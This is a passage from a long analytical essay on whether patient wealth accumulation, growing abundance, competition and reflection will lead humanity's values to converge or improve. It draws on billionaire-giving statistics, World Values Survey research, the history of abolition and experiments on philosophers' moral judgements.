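The patient group owns 6.6% of all wealth after a century, half of it after about 237 years, and 99% after about 473 years. Its starting share makes little difference, since a group that began with a millionth of the world's wealth would still own half of it after about 711 years.

Christiano thought we haven't seen this in history partly because people can't pass on their values reliably. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation has to hire staff whose values gradually change what it does. In the example, the ratio of patient to impatient wealth rises by a factor of 1.79 over a 30-year generation. If more than 44% of patient wealth passes to impatient heirs or trustees, and none flows the other way, the patient group's share shrinks. Christiano expected machine intelligence to reduce this problem by letting people control their successors' values directly.

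The membership of the ultra-wealthy also changes quickly today. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino 2026) reports an unpublished estimate by Altrata, a company that collects data on the wealthy, that about 70% of the ultra-wealthy in 2040 will be people who aren't in that group now. This doesn't show that old fortunes will shrink, because newcomers would also make up 70% if the group more than tripled and nobody left. But Altrata also expects most future billionaires to be self-made. If most large fortunes come from founding a successful company, and founders are no more patient than anyone else, saving has less influence on who becomes rich.

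### Whether patient people have good values

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, identifies three premises in Christiano's argument. The first is that the people who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it. The second is that, judged by Christiano's own values, these people's values are on the whole only modestly worse than his. The third is that the future will be good if people with such values have most of the influence. Crawford argues that we should not be confident in any of the three.

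His main objection is that religious fanatics, Maoists and ethnic supremacists also care about the distant future. To explore what follows, he uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is a group's share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and *f̄* is the average rate. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. In Crawford's first example, people who care about the future and roughly share Christiano's values start at 1% and spread 10% faster each year than everyone else. Crawford says they reach 5% within 7 years, but the equation gives about 17. Either way, their share eventually approaches 100%, as long as no other group spreads faster.

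He then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2%. The fanatics spread at a rate of 1.8, the people with good values at 1.5 and the rest at 1. The share with good values rises to just over 20% and then falls. After 20 steps, the equation gives 1.2% for people with good values and nearly 99% for fanatics.

Fanatics need a lasting advantage to win like this. In another of Crawford's examples, people with good values start at 5% and spread at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. At every step, one fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8. Although some fanatical group is always growing faster, the people with good values can still come to outnumber the fanatics, because no fanatical group stays the fastest for long.

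The model doesn't establish which rates are realistic. Crawford grants that impartial concern for others appeals to many people in peaceful times, but fanatical movements have spread fast when people were frightened and wanted a strong group identity. People with good values may gain influence by reasoning well and cooperating, while fanatics may gain it by ruthlessly seizing power. Christiano gives a reason to expect patient people to grow richer than impatient ones, but no comparable reason to expect kind patient people to grow richer than cruel ones. Forethought adds that impatience might be correct. If we ought to give less weight to the distant future, selection would gradually remove the people who do.

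Crawford also doubts that people who care about the future will have more influence over it than people who don't. Those who share Christiano's values may hesitate to take drastic action, because they know it could have terrible consequences and that they might change their minds about ethics, while someone with short-term aims may not hesitate. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have long-lasting effects whatever its motive. However, people who hesitate to take drastic action can still invest their savings for centuries, so hesitation is a serious disadvantage mainly if someone less scrupulous can take permanent control before those savings have grown.

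The remaining premise fails if well-meaning people can't turn their influence into good results. Crawford points out that they might build AI systems that don't share their values, or spread values they would reject on reflection.

The main lesson for anyone trying to shape values now is that selection for patience changes how much patient people own without changing what they want. Suppose patient people with good values own 0.3% of the world's wealth, patient people with bad values own 0.7%, and impatient people own the rest. If both patient groups save equally, the people with good values eventually own 30% of all wealth. If a campaign persuades patient people who own 0.1% of the world's wealth to switch from bad values to good ones, that share rises to 40%. Persuading impatient people with the same amount of wealth has no effect in the end unless they also become patient, in which case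 the share rises to about 36%.

Someone who accepts the argument for selection should try to influence people who already plan for the distant future, or persuade people with good values to save. Christiano, however, expected altruistic values to gain influence anyway, so he was more concerned with preventing disruptions than with spreading altruism. His view makes sense if patient people mostly have good values already, but Crawford's fanatics cast doubt on that premise.

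### Running out of things to buy for oneself

People might also spend more of their wealth on helping others simply because they become very rich. A second house usually adds less to its owner's life than the first did, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. But if she cares about saving children from malaria, the thousandth child she saves may matter to her as much as the first. If so, as she gets richer, another dollar spent on herself becomes worth less to her than a dollar spent on others.

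Forethought represents this with the function *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself, *y* is what she spends altruistically, and *f* rises more and more slowly. Suppose *f*(*x*) is 1,000,000 × ln *x*, with both amounts in dollars a year. Another dollar spent on herself adds 1,000,000/*x* to *U*, while another dollar spent on others always adds 1. She therefore spends the first million dollars on herself and gives away the rest. With an income of $10 million she gives away 90%, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%.

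Even very weak altruism could have this effect. If she cared a thousandth as much about others, she would start giving only once her income passed $1 billion, but would still give away 99.9% of a $1 trillion income. Forethought thinks that after AGI, the people who decide how society goes could be millions or even billions of times richer than we are.

The result depends on the shape of the function. If she instead maximises 94 × ln *x* + 6 × ln *y*, both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and she gives away 6% of her income whether she earns $50,000 or $50 trillion.

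Self-interest can also be linear. Forethought imagines people who think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or who want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies, or want larger works of art than their rivals have. Such contests for status could absorb any amount of wealth, since the more one rival spends, the more the others must spend to win. Buying sports teams may be a small present-day example. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) counts 201 billionaires who own a direct stake in a team, although it says these purchases have become more like ordinary investments.

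If a person's self-interest and altruism are both linear in resources, she will spend every extra dollar on whichever she values more per dollar. Someone who gets 1% more satisfaction per dollar from copying herself than from helping others would spend all her extra income on copies. An unselfish linear preference could still be misguided if it belongs to a fanatic or to someone who has never considered whether his cause is worthwhile.

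### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires are a rough test of the argument because they can already buy almost anything they want for themselves. Forethought assumes they own $16 trillion and earn a real return of 5%, or $800 billion a year. It estimates they give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of that income.

The wealth figure matched the 2025 *Forbes* list, on which 3,028 billionaires owned $16.1 trillion (Fortune, 2025). But the March 2026 list has 3,428 billionaires worth $20.1 trillion, according to Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026). Altrata counts more billionaires but less wealth, with 3,795 people owning $15.1 trillion in 2025. Assuming the same return and giving, the share given away would be 5.0% using the 2026 *Forbes* total and 6.6% using Altrata's.

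The figure for giving is less certain. Forethought started from an estimate that everyone with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, so Forethought assumed that they also gave about a quarter of the money, or roughly $50 billion. Giving may have risen since. According to Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle (2026), the 50 largest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024 after inflation. If all billionaires increased their giving by 35% from $50 billion, they would now give 6.7% of a 5% return on the newer *Forbes* total. The American tally is also imperfect, because it includes pledges and, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), leaves out about $7 billion from MacKenzie Scott.

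Separate figures lead to a similar estimate. A Fortune (2025) article reports that American billionaires publicly gave or pledged about $185 billion over a decade and now hold $5.7 trillion. Those gifts and pledges average $18.5 billion a year, or 6.5% of what their current wealth would earn annually at a 5% return. The comparison is rough because the billionaires were poorer earlier in the decade and some gifts were private.

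So Forethought's 6% is still reasonable given its assumed return, but actual returns have recently been far higher. The combined wealth of the billionaires on the *Forbes* list rose by $4 trillion in a year, partly because about 400 people joined the list, and $50 billion is just over 1% of that increase.

A low figure for giving is harder to interpret. Forethought notes that billionaires reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. Patient altruists would also reinvest, to give more later. Low giving today could therefore be a sign of the behaviour that Christiano's argument relies on.

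Where fortunes end up is more informative. Altrata expects billionaires to pass $6.6 trillion to their spouses and children over the next decade, about 13 times what they would give away at $50 billion a year. According to Fortune, only nine of the Giving Pledge's 256 signers have fulfilled their public promise to give away most of their wealth. The original 57 American signers have become 166% richer after inflation. Many signers could still keep their promise in their wills, but so far their fortunes have grown faster than they have given money away.

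If abundance makes people more altruistic, the proportion they give should rise as they get richer. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says it didn't rise in the two previous waves of American wealth concentration, when giving by the wealthy stayed at about 1% to 1.5% a year. If that means 1% to 1.5% of their wealth, it is several times the rate in Forethought's estimate. But a flat rate at either level looks more like the giving of the person who always gives 6% than that of the person who gives away everything above $1 million.

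Averages also hide large differences between people. In a *Forbes* ranking reprinted by Graphic Online, three-quarters of the richest Americans had given away less than 5% of their fortunes, and 40% had given less than 1%, while Warren Buffett had given $64.8 billion. So far, some very rich people behave as the abundance argument predicts, but most don't. The AI boom may soon provide a better test. CGD, a think tank that studies global development, cites an estimate that the boom could lead to between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in intended giving. The upper figure is twice Forethought's figure for all billionaires today.

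If the abundance argument is right, campaigns to make people care more about others would achieve little among the very rich. The woman who gives away everything above $1 million would give 99.9999% of an income of $1 trillion, and someone a thousand times less altruistic would still give 99.9%. Their views about what is good would make far more difference, because those views would determine how they used almost all of that money. But if someone's self-interest is linear too, a small change in how much she cares about others could have a huge effect. The person who slightly prefers copies of herself would switch all her marginal spending to others if she came to care about them 2% more.

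### Too little time

Saving takes a long time to change who controls the world. In the compound-growth example, the patient group's share rises only from 1% to 1.8% in the first 30 years, so an early lock-in would leave it with very little influence. But if returns rose to 50% a year and both groups still reinvested the same proportions, the patient group would own half of all wealth after about 30 years instead of 237.

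But faster growth may not reach everyone at once. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's economic output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take one country from 15% to 95%. The savers in the example would need about 240 years to increase their share that much. If better technology let a country do it in a few decades, the values of its leaders would matter much more than anyone's saving habits.

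Abundance could change behaviour within a single lifetime, but only if people become rich before they make lasting decisions. A ruler who fixes society's goals while he still fears his rivals may put his own security first, even if he would have been generous a century later. Trade might speed up the shift of resources to people who value the distant future more, if impatient people sold them their claims on it.

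### Competition for power

Another problem with selection for patience is that it favours people who never spend anything on what they value. Suppose two groups each own half of the world's wealth and earn 5% a year. One spends a tenth of its return on helping people, and the other reinvests everything. The generous group's share of the wealth falls to 1% in about 960 years. Christiano would answer that people who understood this would wait and help others later. But if the competition never ends, it may never be safe for them to start spending.

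Assadi describes how this could happen in space. Settlers who use resources only to reproduce and claim more territory might gradually outcompete those who also want to use them for other things. Digital minds could change in a similar way, since people could easily copy them and modify them to work better. The most productive might be those that enjoy their work, or those that are terrified of doing it badly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete.

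Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and survive, even though Assadi thinks this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Such examples from modern life may seem to count against these predictions, but he gives two reasons why the freedom to keep disadvantageous practices might not last. First, if economic growth eventually stops and population keeps growing, people may again live close to subsistence and have nothing to spare for what they value. Second, rapid technological change now keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so no single way of life has time to displace the others, but one might if technology stops changing.

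Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this kind of evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but harmful. Rivals could agree to restrain themselves without a government over them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their competitors, as the most isolated hunter-gatherers could before farmers learned to cross oceans. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

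P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If the three conditions have a 60%, 60% and 50% chance of failing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 18%, assuming humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover. Assadi concludes that we can dismiss such a future only if we are very confident that at least one condition will hold. We needn't be very confident about any particular one. If each had a 21% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be less than 1%. But if the failures have a common cause, each makes the next more likely. For example, a world too divided to form a world government may also be too divided to reach agreements.

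A future shaped by evolutionary competition need not be terrible, since competition did much to produce today's world, which contains many good things. But there is no obvious reason to expect competition to favor what is most valuable, and if only a narrow range of futures would be very good, it could easily lead to one outside that range.

Spreading values has little lasting effect under uncontrolled competition unless those values also help people compete. A campaign for kindness to digital minds might fail even if almost everyone agreed with it, because owners who worked the minds harder would grow richer. Agreement would still help rivals coordinate, since people who want the same outcome have less reason to break a deal. Prosperity might also help, because someone who already has plenty gains less by robbing a neighbour. Like the abundance argument, this reasoning fails if people's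 desire for more never diminishes.

The campaigner might therefore do more good by helping rivals reach agreements they can enforce. Assadi warns that any attempt to stop the competition may fail, because competition that overrides other deliberate choices may override this one too. He also thinks moving towards a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny, and that promoting coordination between countries may be more promising. People have coordinated on a small scale without a government to enforce the rules. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They monitored one another, which would be much harder for rivals in different solar systems.

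## Historical and survey evidence about moral convergence

If wealth, education or reflection draws people towards the same values, people's beliefs over recent decades and centuries should show signs of it. The best record for recent decades is the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. Researchers have used its results to argue both that humanity is moving in a single moral direction and that countries are growing further apart.

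### Two findings from one survey

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the answers with two scales. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how much religion matters in a society. The second runs from survival values, which put security and the group first, to self-expression values, which give people more freedom to plan their own lives. In their account, countries tend to become more secular as they industrialise and more self-expressive as they shift to a service and knowledge economy. People who grow up safe and prosperous can care less about obedience and more about autonomy.

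According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries' relative positions have stayed very stable. But populations that became richer, better educated and longer-lived have moved towards the secular and self-expressive ends of the map's two scales. Welzel calls values that favour individual freedom over obedience "emancipative". *Emancipating Sexuality*, a study of surveys from 1981 to 2008, reports that these values were still rising in the 2011–2014 wave.

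In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the same survey to measure how far apart countries' values are. They analyzed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022 to 40 questions asked in all seven waves. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, found each country's average, and calculated the standard deviation of these averages in each wave, which rises as countries' answers spread out. As a second measure, they calculated how far each country was from the median country on each question.

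Both measures rose. Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions, and most on emancipative values. Between the first wave and the last, the spread of views on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%, and the spread on euthanasia by 61%. Values in rich Western countries moved away from those in the rest of the world. When Australians and Pakistanis first took part, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

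The average change was much smaller than these examples suggest. Across all 40 questions, the standard deviation rose by about 0.004 per wave, or 0.024 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different countries took part in different waves, so newcomers with unusual values could have increased the spread. To rule this out, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the median in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, so newcomers don't explain all of the divergence. It has slowed, though, with no significant difference between the two later decades.

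Countries can all move in the same direction and still grow apart if some move faster. On the 0-to-1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Inglehart and Welzel would expect, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

A widening gap between two countries' values doesn't rule out eventual agreement. Suppose acceptance of divorce in one country is 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% at forty-year intervals. A second country follows the same path forty years later, with 10%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The gap grows from zero to 40 points, stays there for forty years and then closes. Surveys from only the first forty years would show divergence.

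The recent slowdown fits this explanation, but other results don't. Pakistanis moved in the opposite direction from Australians on obedience, instead of following them later. On the seven questions with the most divergence, average views in Asia and Africa have stayed roughly stable, even though several Asian countries have become rich. Income per person doubled in both Hong Kong and Canada over the twenty years in which their views on homosexuality moved apart. Neighbouring countries have become more alike. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. If these trends continue, the result will look more like regional convergence than global convergence.

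*Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* (2026), a news report, describes research by Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago, who also found growing differences between countries from 1981 to 2017. He too used the World Values Survey, so this is not independent confirmation. His Chinese census data are more informative, because they record how people live rather than what they tell interviewers. Rice farming required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, and traditionally rice-growing regions of China have more collectivist cultures than wheat-growing ones. Few Chinese people still farm, but since the 1980s the regions have grown further apart in how many people live alone and how many households contain three generations. Talhelm compares modernisation to water on a seed. With more money, people who value family closeness buy houses large enough for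 their grandparents, while people who value independence move out.

Education may have a different effect from wealth. The London School of Economics describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. Russians with little education had very different values from Americans, while Russians with degrees were much closer to them. Education did not bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India. Better-informed people may reach similar conclusions, as we would expect if reflection produces convergence, or graduates may have absorbed the Western ideas that universities in many countries teach. To separate the two explanations, we could compare graduates who studied mostly Western authors with graduates who learned equally demanding material from other traditions.

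### Was abolition bound to happen?

We can't learn much from forty years of surveys about changes that take centuries. The most striking such change is the rejection of slavery. Aristotle described the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting, but slavery is now illegal in every country. If reasoning or economic growth made this change likely, other moral errors may disappear in the same way, but if it depended on a few unusual events, we should be less confident that later generations will correct our mistakes.

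Many Britons disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives the American Revolution a central role in turning this dislike into a political campaign in the 1780s. American colonists complained that Britain was enslaving them, British critics pointed out that many colonists owned slaves, and each side blamed the other for the slave trade. Defeat then left many Britons anxious about their nation's character, and opposing the trade became a way to show that the empire deserved respect. Quakers and evangelical Anglicans also had their own reasons to join the cause. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, slaveholders in North America and the Caribbean could have lobbied Parliament together. Brown concludes that the movement might easily never have formed.

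Other historians have argued that economic change made abolition likely. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams held that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies declined and its manufacturers came to prefer free trade. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Emancipation was also expensive, since the 1833 act gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation. The Dutch, who had one of the world's most commercial economies, kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

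These objections don't rule out a weaker economic claim. People had criticised slavery for centuries with little result, perhaps partly because few could picture a prosperous economy without it. As wage labour spread, reformers could point to a working alternative.

Ideas about natural rights were also spreading on both sides of the Atlantic. Vermont's constitution of 1777 prohibited adult slavery, Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. This suggests that abolition did not depend entirely on a small group of British campaigners. But the revolutions in these places were connected, and Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, so the spread of these ideas did not guarantee lasting abolition.

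Brown could be right about the 1780s even if abolition was likely in the long run. If a successful movement had only a 5% chance of starting in any given decade, it would have a 40% chance of starting within a century and 79% within three. In that case, the British campaigners spared enormous numbers of people from slavery but probably didn't change what humanity would eventually believe. This assumes that the chance stayed at 5%, and it could have fallen if slaveholders had grown richer or racist theories had become more respectable. Timing would also have mattered permanently if some event had locked in the values of the day before a movement began.

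### Huemer's argument from liberalisation

The causes of British abolition may not explain why slavery ended everywhere. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes the same point about the United States. Lincoln freed slaves partly to help win a war, but it would be odd if every other country had also happened to have a local reason to end slavery. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) treats abolition as part of a much wider trend towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

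1. Over several centuries, societies across the world have become more liberal on war, torture, slavery, women's votes, democracy and empire.
2. We should expect this if liberalism is roughly correct and some people can recognise moral truths, even unreliably.
3. Explanations that appeal only to genes, emotions or culture leave it as a coincidence.
4. So the best explanation is that liberalism is roughly correct.

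Huemer attributes moral progress to the few people in any society who are slightly less biased than the rest, rather than to the injustice of slavery somehow acting on people's brains. These people see a little more of the moral truth than their neighbours, though not all of it. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to atheists. Once his readers accepted toleration for believers, a later generation could extend it to atheists too. Reformers also tend to be writers, professors and political leaders, so they have more influence than the people who defend the old view.

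If Huemer is right about this process, a society can begin with terrible values and still improve, even if no individual reflects perfectly. That would support the donor who trusts later generations.

A shared trend across many societies is stronger evidence of moral convergence if the societies changed independently. Suppose twenty societies are each as likely to become less liberal as more liberal. If they change independently, the chance that all twenty become more liberal is about one in a million. If eighteen of them follow the other two, the chance is one in four. In practice, societies influenced each other a great deal. In 1850, British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian waters, and Brazil passed an effective ban on slave imports the same year. Changes on different issues were also connected, since several leaders of the American campaign for women's votes began as abolitionists.

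### Rival explanations

Forethought suggests three other explanations for the spread of liberal values, none of which requires moral truth or would lead us to expect further progress.

Liberalisation could be a single wave that happened to start in countries that became powerful. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. The division of Germany after 1945 shows how much power can matter, because the west became a liberal democracy under Western occupation while the east became a communist state under Soviet occupation. Yet many East Germans demanded free elections in 1989, after forty years of communist education, so the occupiers' values had not replaced everyone's own. If the wave explanation is right, liberal values should retreat when liberal countries lose power, and should be rare wherever those countries had little influence.

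Industrial economies may instead favour liberal values, perhaps because they need educated workers who can choose their own jobs. Huemer objects that we would still need separate explanations for women's suffrage, democracy and the rejection of torture. But industrialisation could have many effects. Literate urban workers can organise and demand the vote, and women who earn wages have more power to demand it too. A better objection is that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had industrial economies and used forced labour on a huge scale. Jackson and Medvedev also found that richer countries within Europe had more distinctive values, but found no significant link between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. If this explanation is right, newly rich countries should liberalise whatever their culture, and liberal values should weaken if AI makes human labour worthless, since the economy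 would no longer need free and educated workers.

People may also adopt liberal values because they benefit from conforming. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government put intense pressure on it, including by seizing church property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he had received a revelation, and the church gave up new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A survey would show that their views had converged with those of other Americans, but not whether they would have done so without that pressure.

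Beliefs that begin under pressure can become sincere, so we can't identify conformity just by checking whether people keep their views once the pressure ends. The Mormon church gave up polygamy under government pressure, for example, but most Mormons alive today grew up believing that polygamy was wrong. A better test is to look at why the first people changed their minds. Conformity is the more likely explanation if they changed only when a powerful neighbour threatened them or offered trade, while reflection is more likely if they changed after hearing arguments, even though it left them worse off in some way.

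*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) offers a broader alternative based on self-interest and empathy. Most people have never liked being bullied, so they demand better treatment whenever they are strong enough to get it. American revolutionaries declared that all men were created equal but kept slaves. An enslaved woman named Bett heard a reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared everyone free and equal, and won her freedom in court. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries applied equality only to themselves if they had recognised a moral truth about it. Huemer could answer that reformers, like Locke, see only part of the truth, so this example fits both views.

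Cofnas also shows that some of Huemer's evidence may not concern values. Huemer cites the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. But better policing can reduce violence without any moral discovery. The American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, and Cofnas points out that nobody thinks Americans disapprove of murder more now than they did then.

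Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's explanation has a hole. Self-interest might itself lead people to moral truths, if those are truths about the rules that rational people would accept for their own benefit. In that case, the victims of slavery would have been both pursuing their interests and pointing out a moral truth.

The best evidence for Huemer's view would be a society that adopted liberal values because of good arguments, despite having little contact with liberal powers and gaining nothing from those values. No society today is isolated enough to provide a clean test. The Mohists of ancient China are a partial example. They argued for impartial concern and against wars of aggression more than two thousand years ago, which suggests that people can reach some liberal ideas from a very different starting point. But their school disappeared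 within a few centuries, so their example doesn't show that whole societies tend to adopt such ideas.

We should probably give Huemer's argument some weight but not much. Suppose you start out 30% confident that reflection leads people towards moral truth. If the history of liberalisation is twice as likely if this is true than if it is false, your confidence should rise to about 46%. If the rival explanations account for the history well, so that it is only 1.2 times as likely, your confidence should rise to about 34%.

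### Judging the past by present values

Huemer's argument also assumes that the changes were improvements. We learned our values from the same history we are judging, so we should expect history to seem to have moved in the right direction. Even values that changed at random would seem to have improved if we judged them by where they ended up, because they would tend to get closer to that point over time.

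Huemer's partial answer is that we would expect culture and evolution to make people favour their own group and admire conquest, but liberal values oppose both tendencies. This gives us some reason to trust those values, whether or not we find them attractive. He also compares moral progress to science. Most people who know the age of the Earth learned it from their culture, and they can trust it because scientists used a reliable method. But scientists can test their methods by making predictions, and it is much less clear how to test a method for finding moral truths without assuming that some moral views are correct.

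One possible test is to look at people who understood both sides of a dispute and changed their minds. If many thoughtful people moved from defending slavery to opposing it, and few moved the other way, that is evidence that reflection favoured abolition. John Newton, a former captain of slave ships, published an attack on the slave trade in 1788. But he had left the sea more than thirty years earlier, and he wrote only after the abolition campaign had begun. Reflection, the campaign, or both may have changed his mind.

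People can also easily overlook ways the world has become worse. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Forethought replies that people who point out moral regress often have to defend views that are now unpopular. A total utilitarian, for instance, might regret that families became smaller. If American women had kept having an average of at least four children each, more than a billion people might now live in the United States. Forethought accepts that this and its other examples are open to dispute.

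Incarceration is harder to classify. Forethought counts its huge rise as a possible regress because it causes so much suffering. But prison replaced many executions and public tortures, which Huemer counts as progress. Whether punishment has improved overall depends on how we weigh a few people's horrible deaths against many people's years in prison.

Factory farming is the most serious example. According to Forethought, it did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms accounted for the slaughter of over 70 billion land animals. Huemer could say that attitudes to animals haven't worsened, and Cofnas notes that concern for their welfare has grown in many parts of the world. If so, attitudes improved while the treatment of animals became far worse. Later generations could hold better values than ours and still cause more harm, if new technology makes the harm easy to cause and keeps it out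 of sight.

### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Even if past moral progress was real, the process behind it may not work for those who can't fight for better treatment themselves, such as chickens. Women, colonised peoples and black Americans won better treatment partly by organising, protesting and striking. Enslaved people also did much to end slavery. They overthrew it in Haiti, and tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica shortly before Parliament voted for emancipation.

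Concern for animals shows that people can care about victims who never protest, perhaps partly because they want their views to be consistent. Someone who condemns dog fighting but buys cheap pork may struggle to explain the difference. But she can restore consistency by giving up pork, by finding some distinction between dogs and pigs, or by deciding that dog fighting isn't so bad. Victims who can protest make the last two options harder to choose, but animals can't do this.

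Digital minds might not protest either. Forethought points out that developers could design them never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude, though it might still be bad for them. On many views it is good to create new people with happy lives, but people who never exist can't object to being left out. To treat either group well, a civilisation would have to care about these questions without hearing objections from those affected.

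A campaign to change values makes no difference if people would have reached the same values anyway, so donors should consider how likely that is when choosing which campaigns to support. History gives us some reason to expect people to reach those values anyway when the victims can organise, and much less when they can't. A campaign for digital minds is therefore more likely to change what people eventually do than a campaign for a group that is already winning its own rights, as long as the campaign's effects last until people are creating digital minds in large numbers.

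## Experiments on what reflection and argument do to moral views

No experiment reproduces centuries of reflection. In the closest studies, people think about a moral question for a minute or two, attend one class, or talk with strangers for a weekend. The longest record of the same people's views covers eleven years. But unlike historians, experimenters can choose who hears an argument, which helps them separate its effect from the effects of wealth, law or a powerful neighbour.

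### Professional philosophers

If better reasoning would end moral disagreement, people trained to reason about morality should be harder to sway with irrelevant details. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgments about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. For example, 62% of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order endorsed the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them, compared with 46% of those who saw the other order.

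In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker in front of it or drops a person into its path through a trapdoor.

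People who read the sidetrack case first rated it 3.2 on average, while people who read it second rated it 4.2. That one-point shift is more than half the 1.6-point average difference between diverting the boxcar and pushing the hiker. Of those who read about diverting first, 24% rated the two acts as equally bad, compared with 45% of those who read about pushing first. The order affected philosophers as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when the sidetrack case came second, but there were only 99 of them, so their larger shift could be chance.

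Half the participants were also asked to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the other participants. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't detectably reduce the influence of the order of the cases.

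Wording mattered even more. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When problems of this kind described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described the same outcomes in terms of deaths, 79% did. One defence is that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second problem people read as much as the first, but choices on the second were closer to an even split.

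These results support Lukas Gloor's worry that the moral views a person ends up with may depend on the order in which she meets the arguments. But 98 seconds is very little reflection, and someone who returned to the same cases for a year, in many different orders, might settle on a stable view. The second study also gives some reason to think that principles are more stable than judgements about cases. Order no longer significantly affected how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which 59% endorsed in one order and 62% in the other. Another principle was less stable, since 32% of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor said it was morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

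Philosophers who have reflected for decades still disagree about the most basic questions in ethics. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. In the survey, 62% favoured moral realism and 26% favoured anti-realism. On what makes acts right, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% towards deontology, which emphasises duties, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Some chose more than one of these theories.

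Among philosophers who chose exactly one of these theories, two picked at random would agree about 34% of the time, compared with 33% if the three theories were equally popular. Philosophers agree much more about what to do in a familiar case. Of those who gave a verdict on whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, 83% said yes, so two of them would agree about 71% of the time. But agreement about a practical case, like that between the two hedonists who would fund the same hospital, is little evidence that people would want the same things done with a galaxy.

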